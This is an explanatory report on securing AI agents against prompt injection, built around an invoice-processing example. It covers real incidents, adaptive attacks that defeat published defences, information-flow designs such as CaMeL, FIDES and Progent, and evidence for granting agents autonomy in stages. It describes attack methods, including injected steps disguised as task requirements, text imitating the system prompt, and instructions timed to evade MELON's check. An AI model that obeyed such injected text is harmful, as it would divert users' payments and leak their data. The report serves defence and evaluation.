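Much of the public evidence from this period still comes from researchers. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four demonstrations in about ten days of July. In one, Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read a user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The extension forged a click that Claude for Chrome accepted as the user's. As in prompt injection, the agent treated an outsider's command as its user's, but the attack isn't strictly prompt injection because the forged click started a task built into the product.

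In August 2026, Underhill reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents with indirect prompt injection. This is evidence that criminals intend to attack agents, but not that such attacks have caused losses.

In December, a developer in China was using an agent to run ordinary queries through the official command-line tool of Alibaba Cloud, a large cloud provider. After about an hour, some queries began to return a block of English text addressed to the agent, containing a request for the computer's login name, its public internet address, the agent's model and task, and the instructions it was working under. Alibaba Cloud said this was a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop returning such messages as prompts (The Hacker News, *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents*,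 2026).

The developer supplied none of the information, and nothing published so far shows that any agent did. His tests indicated that the text came from Alibaba Cloud's own servers, but another forum user couldn't reproduce the result. If he is right, trusting only familiar senders would not have helped, because the connection was genuine. An invoice agent could also receive unwanted instructions from a real supplier's billing system.

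These cases don't show how often prompt injection causes losses. Neither do the surveys of agent incidents from early 2026, because their published results don't separate prompt injections from other incidents.

### Static and adaptive tests

Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks. The defence can do well by recognising those attacks, but a real attacker will write different ones. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or adjusts the attack using knowledge of the defence.

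Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences this way. Ten of the defences target prompt injection and two target jailbreaks. In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes several hostile texts, scores how close each one comes to the attacker's goal, and revises the best. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

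| Defence against prompt injection | Method | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by origin | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% |
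| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The tenth, Data Sentinel, had to be measured differently, but the attack got past it in every case. At least 98% of attacks succeeded against the two jailbreak defences. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the twelve defences were near zero.

The human participants collectively succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

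These results show that an attacker with enough time and computing power can break the defences, but not how much effort it takes. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker generous resources, and their search attack on the classifiers had access to each classifier's confidence score. A fraudster who emails invoices can't see those scores and may not even learn whether an attempt failed. However, if the company uses a product anyone can buy, the fraudster can practise on another copy first. The tests also used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones resist better.

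### Marking untrusted text

One defence is to tell the model which text to distrust. The harness might wrap each invoice in a pair of labels and instruct the model to treat everything between them as data. Prompt Sandwiching instead repeats the clerk's request after the invoice, so that the last instruction the model reads is legitimate.

These two defences cut attack success rates to as low as 1% on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that use tools. The adaptive attacks that beat them often presented the attacker's step as something the user's task required. For example, an invoice might state that the payment system accepts a payment only after the agent has confirmed the supplier's new bank details. Reminding the model to pay the invoice doesn't help in this case, because the model takes the harmful step in order to pay it.

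Labels are also just text in the prompt. The model learns to follow them in training but can still fail to do so, whereas a parameterised query prevents a database from treating a value as a command.

### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can train a model to prioritise the system prompt over the user's instructions, and the user's instructions over text from tools. The training examples include documents with planted instructions, and developers reward the model for continuing with the user's task.

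StruQ and MetaSecAlign trained models on attacks prepared in advance. MetaSecAlign let through 2% of the fixed AgentDojo attacks but 96% of those the researchers' search produced. Many successful attacks on these trained models imitated the system prompt, so the model gave the attacker's text the same priority as the developer's. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed against new ones. In that work, training gave real protection only when developers generated new attacks against the model throughout training, and then mainly against attacks of the same type.

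The advantage of training over the other methods is that the model judges a request in context. A request to update bank details may be normal in a message from the purchasing department but suspicious in white text on an invoice, and a model that sees the whole task has some chance of telling the two apart.

### Classifiers and hidden tests

A classifier is a separate model that checks incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an attack. A company can add one without changing the agent, and can add another to check the agent's output.

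Classifiers have trouble detecting malicious text that looks harmless out of context. One attack that got past Protect AI's classifier read like a routine note about company policy, requiring the agent to delete a certain file whenever it moved a calendar appointment. A stricter classifier would catch more of these attacks but also block more legitimate messages. For example, genuine letters from suppliers about changing banks resemble fraudulent ones, so an accounts department with a strict classifier would probably spend much of its time releasing genuine letters that were blocked.

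Combining several classifiers didn't stop the attacks either. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attackers, who may well send most of the hostile invoices a company receives.

Data Sentinel and MELON both rely on a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret code and asks it to repeat the code while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. Attacks succeeded by subtly redefining the task while leaving the model able to repeat the code. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the same tool call appears in both runs, MELON attributes it to the incoming text. An attacker who knows this can write instructions that take effect only in the run with the user's request.

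### Output filters and the secret-leak test

An output filter checks what the model has written before anyone receives it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) compared an output filter with other common defences. The researchers put three secrets, such as a database access code, in a chatbot's system prompt. An automated attacker sent ten messages per round and learned from the replies. It made more than 20,000 attacks across nine configurations, one of which had no defence.

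| Defence | Round of the critical leak |
|---|---|
| Screening of inputs | 39 |
| Security rules in the prompt | 49 |
| Labels around the user's text | 84 |
| Priority levels written in the prompt | 247 |
| Security rules at the start and end | 277 |
| Output filter | None in 500 rounds |

None of these defences had a critical leak in the first 25 rounds. The researchers defined a critical leak as a score of at least 0.9 out of 1. The scores then stayed low for a long time before jumping suddenly, so a company that stopped testing after 250 attempts would have missed all of these failures.

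The output filter blocked any reply that contained a piece of the system prompt. No leaks occurred in repeated runs of 5,000 attacks each, whether the filter was used alone or with the other defences. Deep and colleagues conclude that every defence relying on the model failed and that application code should enforce security limits.

The second claim is too strong for the paper's data. Without the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks on the combined defences leaked something, but none scored above 0.10. A single secret would have scored 0.30, so the attacker never got one. Several weak defences together may therefore hold out much longer than any of them alone, at least against this attacker.

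The filter's perfect score is also partly due to the scoring method, because the filter and the program that counted leaks both searched for exact pieces of text. If the model had spelled a code backwards or translated it into another form, the filter would have let it through and the program would have recorded no leak. Deep and colleagues work mainly at Swept AI, which sells software for testing AI systems, and they recommend that product in the paper.

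The experiment covers only part of what can go wrong with an agent. The attacker was the user, typing directly to a chatbot that had no tools, and the secrets were fixed strings given to the filter in advance. The accounts department can use the same kind of filter where it knows which information must not leave, for instance to block any email to the auditor that contains a supplier's account number. But a filter can't search a payment for the fraudster's account number, because nobody knows it beforehand. Code can instead check that the payee's account number matches the supplier database, which restricts the payments an agent can make without having to recognise an attack.

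EchoLeak also shows that an output filter can fail when the output takes a form its programmers didn't expect. Copilot's link filter was ordinary code, so injected instructions couldn't change how it worked, but it missed one way of writing a link.

### What developers report about their models

Resistance has improved quickly since these studies. Anthropic publishes attack success rates in its system cards, which describe a model's pre-release tests. The figures below come from those cards, as reported by VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

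| Model, 2026 | Setting | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5, June | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
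| Claude Opus 5, July | Browser, 129 scenarios | Not given | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

The same model could be safe in one setting and easy to attack in another. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding test, but when it used a graphical interface, more than one in six attacks succeeded on the first attempt. An invoice agent that opens attachments through a browser may therefore be less secure than one that receives the same text through a narrow tool, even if both run on the same model.

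Added safeguards such as classifiers can greatly help a vulnerable model. *Prompt Injection Robustness* restates Anthropic's browser results, in which safeguards reduced attack success against Opus 4.6 from 80.4% to 7.4%. A later model, Mythos Preview, reached 0.7% without safeguards, so most of the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview came from the model itself.

If Fable 5's 0.41% is a share of all attempts, it means an average of about 0.8 successful attacks per 200-attempt scenario. Those successes could be concentrated in a few scenarios or spread over as many as 82% of them, so a buyer should ask whether a vendor's figure counts successful attempts or scenarios with at least one success. No attacks succeeded against Opus 5, but if the 129 scenarios were a random sample, that result would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%.

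Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test the card covers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) summarises this as "more resistant". However, the card also warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

Developers use different tests, so readers can't use their figures to rank models from different companies. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* runs the same attacks on all of these models, but PromptArmor sells AI security, so high attack success rates are good for its business. *FrontierBreach* plants attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and counts an attack as successful if it achieves a harmful result like data theft.

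| Model | Attack success in PromptArmor's test | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

The intervals of neighbouring models overlap, so the order near the top is uncertain. The gap between the best models and Grok 4.5 is far too large to be chance, so choosing a model is evidently a security decision. Opus 5 scored 10.0% in this test but zero in Anthropic's browser test. Both results could be right because the tests use different tasks and attacks, but the accounts department shouldn't assume that a score of zero in a developer's test means its own invoice processing is safe.

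OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Results since then are compatible with that view. Successful attacks on the best models have become rare in tests, but the models still have no structural barrier like the one that stopped SQL injection.

### Repeated attempts

Sending an invoice costs almost nothing, so an attacker who fails can try again, and each retry raises the overall chance of success. In Gray Swan's general prompt-injection benchmark, reported in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If every attempt independently had that chance, the probability of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)ᵏ.

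| Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63.0% |

The prediction is close at ten attempts but much too high at a hundred. The formula assumes that every scenario is equally easy to attack, but attacks probably succeed fairly often in some scenarios and hardly ever in others. Once an attacker has succeeded in the easy scenarios, further attempts are mostly against the hard ones.

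A simple model with two groups of scenarios fits the figures well. In the model, each attack has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the other 37%. One attempt then succeeds 4.7% of the time on average, ten attempts succeed in about 34% of scenarios, and a hundred succeed in 63%. The real scenarios surely don't divide so neatly, and repeated attempts may also resemble one another, which would widen the gap in the same way. The three figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, or to tell whether a thousand attempts would succeed in more scenarios.

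The average also doesn't describe any one company. Under the two-group model, an invoice agent in the weaker group would have a 54% chance of failing within ten attempts and would almost certainly fail within a hundred, while one in the stronger group would never fail. The accounts department needs to find out which group its agent is in by testing it with its own tools and typical invoices. Testing each attack only once would miss most of the weakness, because an agent in the weaker group resists 92.5% of the time.

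The sudden breakthroughs in Deep and colleagues' experiment suggest that an attacker who learns from failures can do better than one who repeats the same kind of attempt. The company can make learning harder by blocking a sender after the first invoice a classifier catches and by not telling senders why an invoice failed. Neither measure affects an attacker who refines the text on a separate copy of the agent until it works and sends the company only that version.

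## Limiting what an injected instruction can make an agent do

No detector or training method stops every injected instruction, so a company should assume that its agent's model will sometimes follow one. Suppose the hidden white text in an invoice leads the invoice agent's model to attempt a payment to an account ending in 7718. Whether any money moves then depends on what the agent can access and what the code around the model checks.

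### Least privilege, sandboxes and reference monitors

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. To process one furniture invoice, the agent needs the invoice email, the purchase order, the supplier's account number and a way to propose a payment. It doesn't need the contracts folder or permission to change suppliers' bank details. If its credential doesn't cover the contracts folder, an injected instruction to forward the contracts fails even if the model follows it. But the access an agent needs changes from task to task. If it has to email the auditor once a month but keeps that permission all year, an attacker can use it on any day.

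A sandbox, like the one around Codex's commands, limits what a running program can reach. The program that opens attachments, for example, might be able to read only one file and have no network connection. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes IsolateGPT, a design that runs each application in its own isolated environment so that less data can pass between them. A sandbox can't check the content of a permitted action, though. The agent has to reach the payments server, and a payment to the wrong account uses the same connection as a payment to the right one.

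A reference monitor can distinguish between those two payments because it checks actions against a policy before they take effect. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1972 US Air Force study by J. P. Anderson. A monitor must check every action, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify. If the invoice agent could also pay through the bank's website, a monitor on the payments tool alone would miss some payments.

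Narisetty and colleagues combine this with K. J. Biba's integrity model from the 1970s, under which a program that has read untrustworthy data may no longer authorise sensitive actions. Applied strictly, this rule would stop the invoice agent from paying anything, because the agent has to read an outside email before each payment. Three designs from 2025, called CaMeL, FIDES and Progent, offer different ways round this problem.

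### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A company can quickly check whether an agent needs this kind of protection by looking for three features: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, called this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. An attacker needs all three to steal data, so removing any one prevents the theft.

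Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, also covers other kinds of harm. It recommends that an agent have at most two of three properties within one session: processing untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

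The invoice agent has all three, since it reads emails from strangers, looks up suppliers' bank details and sends payments. The company could give the emails to one agent and the payments to another that never sees them. But the first agent has to pass something to the second, and if it passes free text, that text might include the attacker's instruction, such as "update the supplier's account before paying". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) studies injections that cross from one agent to another. The Rule of Two identifies risky agents, but it doesn't specify what can safely pass between the parts when one is split.

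### CaMeL: a plan made before anyone reads the invoice

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in March 2025, builds on a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023 and that *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes. In this pattern, a privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. The privileged model can pass the quarantined model's results along by name but can't read them.

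Suppose the clerk writes, "Pay today's invoice from the furniture supplier if it matches the purchase order." CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the request and the list of tools, and writes a short program. The program fetches the email, extracts the invoice number and amount, looks up the purchase order and the supplier's account, compares the amounts and pays if they match.
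2. Ordinary code, called the interpreter, runs the program.
3. At the extraction step, the interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model, which returns "2093" and "€4,180".
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Anything calculated from a value inherits its labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy function on the tool, its arguments and their labels, and the function allows or denies the call.

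The white text still reaches the quarantined model, which may follow it and return a false amount. But the program already exists, so the text can't add a step to it. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, explains that an injection can only alter the value stored in a variable.

The labels are meant to catch false values. If the program had taken the account number from the email, the label would record that, and a policy that accepts only accounts from the supplier database would refuse the payment. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case, in which an agent sends a message to an address found in an untrusted email. The injection can't change the subject or body, which the program fixed, but the address stays marked as untrusted.

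Without the labels, separating the two models doesn't protect confidential data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, gives an example in which the quarantined model handles an email and some private notes. An injected instruction makes the model quote the notes in its reply, and the program sends the reply as planned. If the notes are labelled private, the interpreter blocks the reply.

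### FIDES: labels inside an ordinary agent loop

CaMeL's plan can't change in response to what the agent reads. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible design from Microsoft called FIDES. The model still chooses each step after completing the last one, but every piece of data has an integrity label and a confidentiality label.

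The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and anything derived even partly from untrusted data is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and when data is combined, only people on every list may read the result. For example, if the clerk and the finance director may read the invoice rows, and the clerk and the auditor may read the audit file, only the clerk may read a document made from both.

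FIDES allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced it. It allows a message only if every recipient is permitted to read the contents. This second policy would block the agent from sending the auditor the raw invoice rows or the monthly totals, because totals calculated from those rows inherit the same permitted readers. Someone therefore has to authorise the release of the totals, either every month or with an exception for that report.

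If the model read an invoice directly, everything it did afterwards would count as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables and showing the model only the variable names. The model can pass a variable to a tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about its contents. It can also open the variable, but then its later payments will fail the check.

FIDES can also limit the form of an answer. If the question is "Does this email report damaged goods?" and the only possible answers are yes and no, an attacker can cause a wrong answer but can't insert an instruction such as "pay account 7718". A company could let the agent act on such answers while hiding the full email from it. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their experiments because few of the test tasks needed it, so its value is less certain.

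### Progent: rules for each call

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the model read everything and checks only its tool calls. Each rule allows or forbids a tool with certain arguments. Forbidding rules take priority, as in Claude Code. Progent also blocks any call that no rule allows.

A model writes the first version of the policy from the clerk's request. This version might allow the agent to read the furniture supplier's emails and look up its purchase orders. As the agent finds more information, the model proposes updates, such as allowing a payment of up to €4,180 to the account ending in 2291.

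Untrusted text can influence these updates, so Progent compares the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. If the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows, the update takes effect at once. Any other update is an expansion and needs approval. If an injected instruction makes the model add account 7718 to the permitted payees, the solver will flag the expansion.

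This protection depends on how narrow the first policy is. If the clerk's request names no account, the model might at first allow payments to any account. An injected instruction could then make the model restrict payments to account 7718 alone. That update removes permissions, so it would take effect without approval. Progent also accepts permanent rules that a task's policy can't override, and the finance director's ban on unverified accounts should be one of them.

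| Design | What chooses the next step | What code checks before a call | Work needed on an existing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | A program written from the user's request | Where each argument came from and who may read it | Rebuild the agent |
| FIDES | The model, with untrusted text hidden | Whether untrusted data influenced the call, and who may read what it sends | Replace the planning code |
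| Progent | The model, which reads everything | The tool's name and arguments | Add a layer between agent and tools |

### Reported security and cost

Each design's developers tested it on AgentDojo, which has 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. In the 2025 results that Narisetty and colleagues report, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

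Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They counted 152 successful attacks against a basic agent and none once code enforced the policies. In banking, the basic agent completed 98.8% of tasks without the policies, while FIDES completed 52.5% with them. Many banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is designed to prevent. The basic agent completed only 37.5% under the same policies, so hiding untrusted text in variables, as FIDES does, recovered some of the loss.

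Progent, also tested on GPT-4o, reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Shi and colleagues automatically approved every policy expansion to imitate a careless user. Without updates, the first policy reduced attack success to 2.5%. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a person would have had few to review. When someone reviewed the policies by hand, no attacks succeeded, but the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness.

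*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) counts the tasks an agent completes without any human approval. It rejects comparisons with an undefended agent because a company would make that agent ask for approval before every consequential action. With OpenAI's o3-mini, a basic agent completed 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks without approval, FIDES completed 50.1%, and the paper's own system, Prudentia, completed 59.1%. Prudentia extends FIDES by telling the model about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them.

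Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse a piece of text as trustworthy, so an email with ten jobs needs one endorsement instead of ten approvals. This could be dangerous for invoices, because a clerk who endorses the furniture invoice has seen the page but not the white text, and FIDES would then treat the hidden instruction as trusted too. The experiment assumed that people would stop every attack, so it didn't test this. It would be safer for the clerk to endorse only the extracted amount and invoice number.

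### Tasks that need a new plan halfway through

Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan as it works. In February 2026 they released AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require this. Each task also contains helpful instructions from third parties, such as a shop's request to log in before paying, so a defence can't succeed by ignoring them all. The results below are for agents running on GPT-4o.

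| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL's perfect security score means little here because the agent completed no tasks. Progent's policy became less accurate as tasks went on and eventually blocked almost every useful tool. Progent did better with Gemini 2.5 Pro, completing 25.0% of tasks, but the undefended agent completed 51.7%.

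Li and colleagues made the test harder by telling the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, although a company would probably send a blocked step to a clerk. They conclude that training models to resist injection may be more practical, since Meta SecAlign completed 55% of the tasks and attacks succeeded about 9% of the time. But they used one fixed style of attack, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks defeated the same kind of training.

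Routine invoices are more like AgentDojo's tasks, since the steps are known in advance. The email about the broken chairs is more like AgentDyn's.

### Adaptive attacks on these designs

Nasr and colleagues tested defences that work on the model or its text, so their results don't show how well CaMeL or Progent would hold up. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), first released in June, tested ten defences, including both. Its attacker is a language model that can't see the agent or the defence. It writes an injection, learns how often it succeeded and tries again, up to six times. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo's banking, messaging and travel tasks.

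| Defence | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard, a classifier | 0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 26.3% |

The classifier blocked every fixed attack but missed more than a quarter of the adaptive ones. One of those was a bill with no obvious command, only a payee's account number and a notice that the payment destination had changed. The user had asked the agent to pay the bill, so it paid the attacker. An attacker can't get past CaMeL or ROPE through wording alone. ROPE, a newer design from Ma and colleagues, blocks sensitive arguments taken from untrusted content.

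Across the five models, adaptive attacks succeeded 0% to 1.8% of the time against CaMeL and 0.5% to 7.7% against Progent. CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by 25 to 51 percentage points, compared with 7 in its original test. The two tests used different models and selections of tasks, so a company can't assume that it would lose only 7 points.

These defences also add less protection when the model itself resists most attacks. With Claude Haiku 4.5, adaptive attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time with no defence and 0.5% with CaMeL, while the share of tasks completed fell from 70.2% to 40.4%. That reduction in attacks would not be worth the lost tasks for an agent that drafts replies to suppliers. It could still be worthwhile for one that makes payments, since an attacker can send many invoices and CaMeL's check doesn't depend on how persuasive they are.

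A stronger attacker might do better than AutoDojo's, which had only six attempts. To save money, Ma and colleagues also developed the attacks on Progent with a different policy-writing model from the one in the final test, so attacks tuned to the final system could succeed more often.

Narisetty and colleagues at LaunchSafe, which develops security tools for agents, ran a small independent test of Progent. Attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2% with Progent, and was 2.6% with an adaptive attack that described the harmful action as already authorised. The test used a weak model (Qwen2.5-7B), eight user tasks from each of three areas and a single handwritten attack template. In one area no attack succeeded even without a defence, which lowers all three averages. The adaptive wording was meant to fool the model that writes the policy, but it may also have made the agent less likely to follow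 the injected instruction, so the 2.6% could reflect a weak attack. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls, and the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%.

The way users phrase requests also affects how often attacks succeed. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user left to outside text. With the PIGuard defence on GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user specified everything, 31.1% when details such as the payee came from a document, and 54.2% when the document also determined the action. The last group had only 24 attack cases, but success rates followed the same order without the defence. "Pay invoice 2093 to the account on file" is therefore a safer request than "deal with today's emails".

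### What a working check still lets through

The check relies on correct labels, and someone has to decide which sources to trust. If a fraudster persuaded a clerk to change the furniture supplier's bank details last month, the false account number is now in the supplier database, and the check treats it as trusted. It also trusts any text that a clerk pastes from an invoice into a request. In the FIDES experiment, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A company doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will use, so it can't count on the same perfect result.

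Information can also leak without appearing in any message. If the agent confirms a payment date only when the company has enough cash, a supplier who receives no confirmation can infer that the company may be short of cash. FIDES tracks data that passes directly into a call, but not what an outsider can infer from which calls the agent makes or when. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system, one involving an error that the attacker triggers. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves that an attacker who sees a blocked request with its arguments can learn about the private notes, whereas showing only the name of the blocked tool is harmless. Error messages that leave the company should therefore omit the arguments.

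An attacker can also do harm through actions that the policy permits. The quarantined model might return a false amount or write a misleading summary for the finance director without making a forbidden call. Code can check an invoice amount against the purchase order, but it has nothing to check a summary against. All the attacks that succeeded against CaMeL in AutoDojo were in travel tasks. Some of AgentDojo's travel attacks only steer the agent towards a different, legitimate hotel, which may explain those successes. Shi and colleagues left such attacks out of their tests because Progent can't stop them.

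*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that people make mistakes when they write Progent's rules by hand, and that the model that updates the rules may loosen them after reading hostile text in a tool's result. The solver can establish that an update adds permissions, but not whether the task needs them. A person has to decide that, and may be as fatigued as any other approver.

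The hardest cases come when the next step has to depend on untrusted text. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem for these designs, and know of no principled account of which such tasks an agent can do securely. In the broken chairs example, the agent can't decide what to do until something has read the supplier's email. A quarantined model could choose from a fixed list, such as "damaged goods", "missing goods" or "no dispute". Based on that choice, the harness would look up the delivery note or send the case to a clerk. A dishonest supplier could still cause the wrong choice, but the company can limit the damage by ensuring that no item on the list leads to a payment above the purchase order or to an unverified account. An email that fits none of the items would have to go to a clerk.

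## Deciding when an agent may act with less supervision

Even with strict limits on the invoice agent's access, someone has to decide which payments a clerk must approve before they are made. A company can give the agent more freedom in stages and decide beforehand what evidence each stage requires. A clerk who has to approve every payment indefinitely will tire and check them less carefully, but if the finance director drops approval because the agent has seemed reliable so far, nobody knows what error rate the company has accepted.

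### Five stages of autonomy

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence needed to enter | Reason to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel running | Handles live invoices, but the harness only records its payment calls | Passes tests on old invoices | Attempts a forbidden action |
| Suggesting | Drafts payments that a clerk enters | Few errors in parallel running | Clerks correct more drafts than expected |
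| Acting after approval | Pays once a clerk approves | The gate holds in tests and clerks catch planted errors | Clerks start missing planted errors |
| Acting with later review | Pays, and a clerk checks afterwards | A low error rate over enough runs, and a tested way to undo mistakes | Errors exceed the limit or surface too late to undo |
| Acting alone within limits | Pays, and a clerk checks a small random sample | The limits hold even when the model tries to break them | Any payment outside the limits |

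In parallel running, the clerk should decide without seeing the agent's answer. When the two disagree, another person should check the invoice, because the clerk may be wrong. Parallel running can't show how the agent handles the results of its own actions. The agent's payments never reach the bank, so it never faces a rejected transfer or a lost confirmation.

Clerks' agreement with the agent is weaker evidence once they have seen its drafts. The company could have them decide a random tenth of invoices before seeing the draft and compare the results.

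*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging whether an agent is at the approval stage by how reviewers behave, regardless of the software's settings. An agent is at this stage only if the logs show that reviewers take time over requests, sometimes edit them and sometimes reject them. If reviewers approve by reflex, the agent belongs at a higher stage, where it handles the whole task and people step in only when it asks for help. By this test, a company may have moved its agent up a stage without anyone deciding to.

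Reviewing an agent's work afterwards is only useful if the company can still undo a mistake when the clerk finds it. For example, if the bank holds the day's payments until five o'clock, a clerk who checks them at four can cancel a bad one. If payments leave at once, the company has to ask the recipient for its money back. A supplier it has used for years will probably agree, but a fraudster won't.

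An agent that acts alone has to stop safely without anyone stepping in. For the invoice agent, that could mean holding all payments, keeping the queue and alerting a clerk. Hsu and colleagues argue that a well-built agent with a tested safe state may be safer than one that depends on an inattentive person.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent makes n payments without a mistake. If its true failure rate is p and failures are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

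(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean payments, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. After 3,000, it could be as high as 0.1%, or ten errors in 10,000 payments. The true rate may be much lower, but the record alone isn't enough to establish that.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the company would need about 4,700 payments to bring the bound back to 0.1%. The agent that matched 1,990 of 2,000 invoices correctly had an observed failure rate of 0.5%, but its true rate could be about 0.85%.

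The company must also fix the number of runs in advance. Suppose it restarts the count after every failure and promotes the agent once it makes 300 clean payments in a row. An agent that fails 1% of the time would reach that target after about 1,900 payments on average, or about five days at 400 a day. If engineers change the agent to correct a fault, the company can fairly start a new count, but it must then discard the earlier successes along with the failures.

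Some actions are too rare for a company ever to collect enough runs to justify less supervision. If the agent handles 300 exact matches a day, it reaches 3,000 in ten working days. At 20 damage claims a day, it needs 150 working days to reach the same number. The auditor's email goes out once a month, so even 300 runs would take 25 years. To justify sending that email unsupervised, the company would have to rely on code that restricts its contents and recipient.

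The bound applies to the number of errors, regardless of their size. With a limit of €500 per payment, ten wrong payments cost at most €5,000, but with a limit of €50,000 they could cost €500,000. A company can therefore accept the same statistical evidence as sufficient for small payments but not for large ones.

The rule also assumes that the runs resemble future work. Suppose 3,000 invoices come from 40 suppliers, and the agent reads each supplier's template either always correctly or always wrongly. The company has tested only 40 templates, and up to about 7% of new suppliers' templates could still cause errors. The record is good evidence for the existing 40 suppliers, so the company could let the agent process their invoices with less supervision and leave new suppliers' invoices with a clerk.

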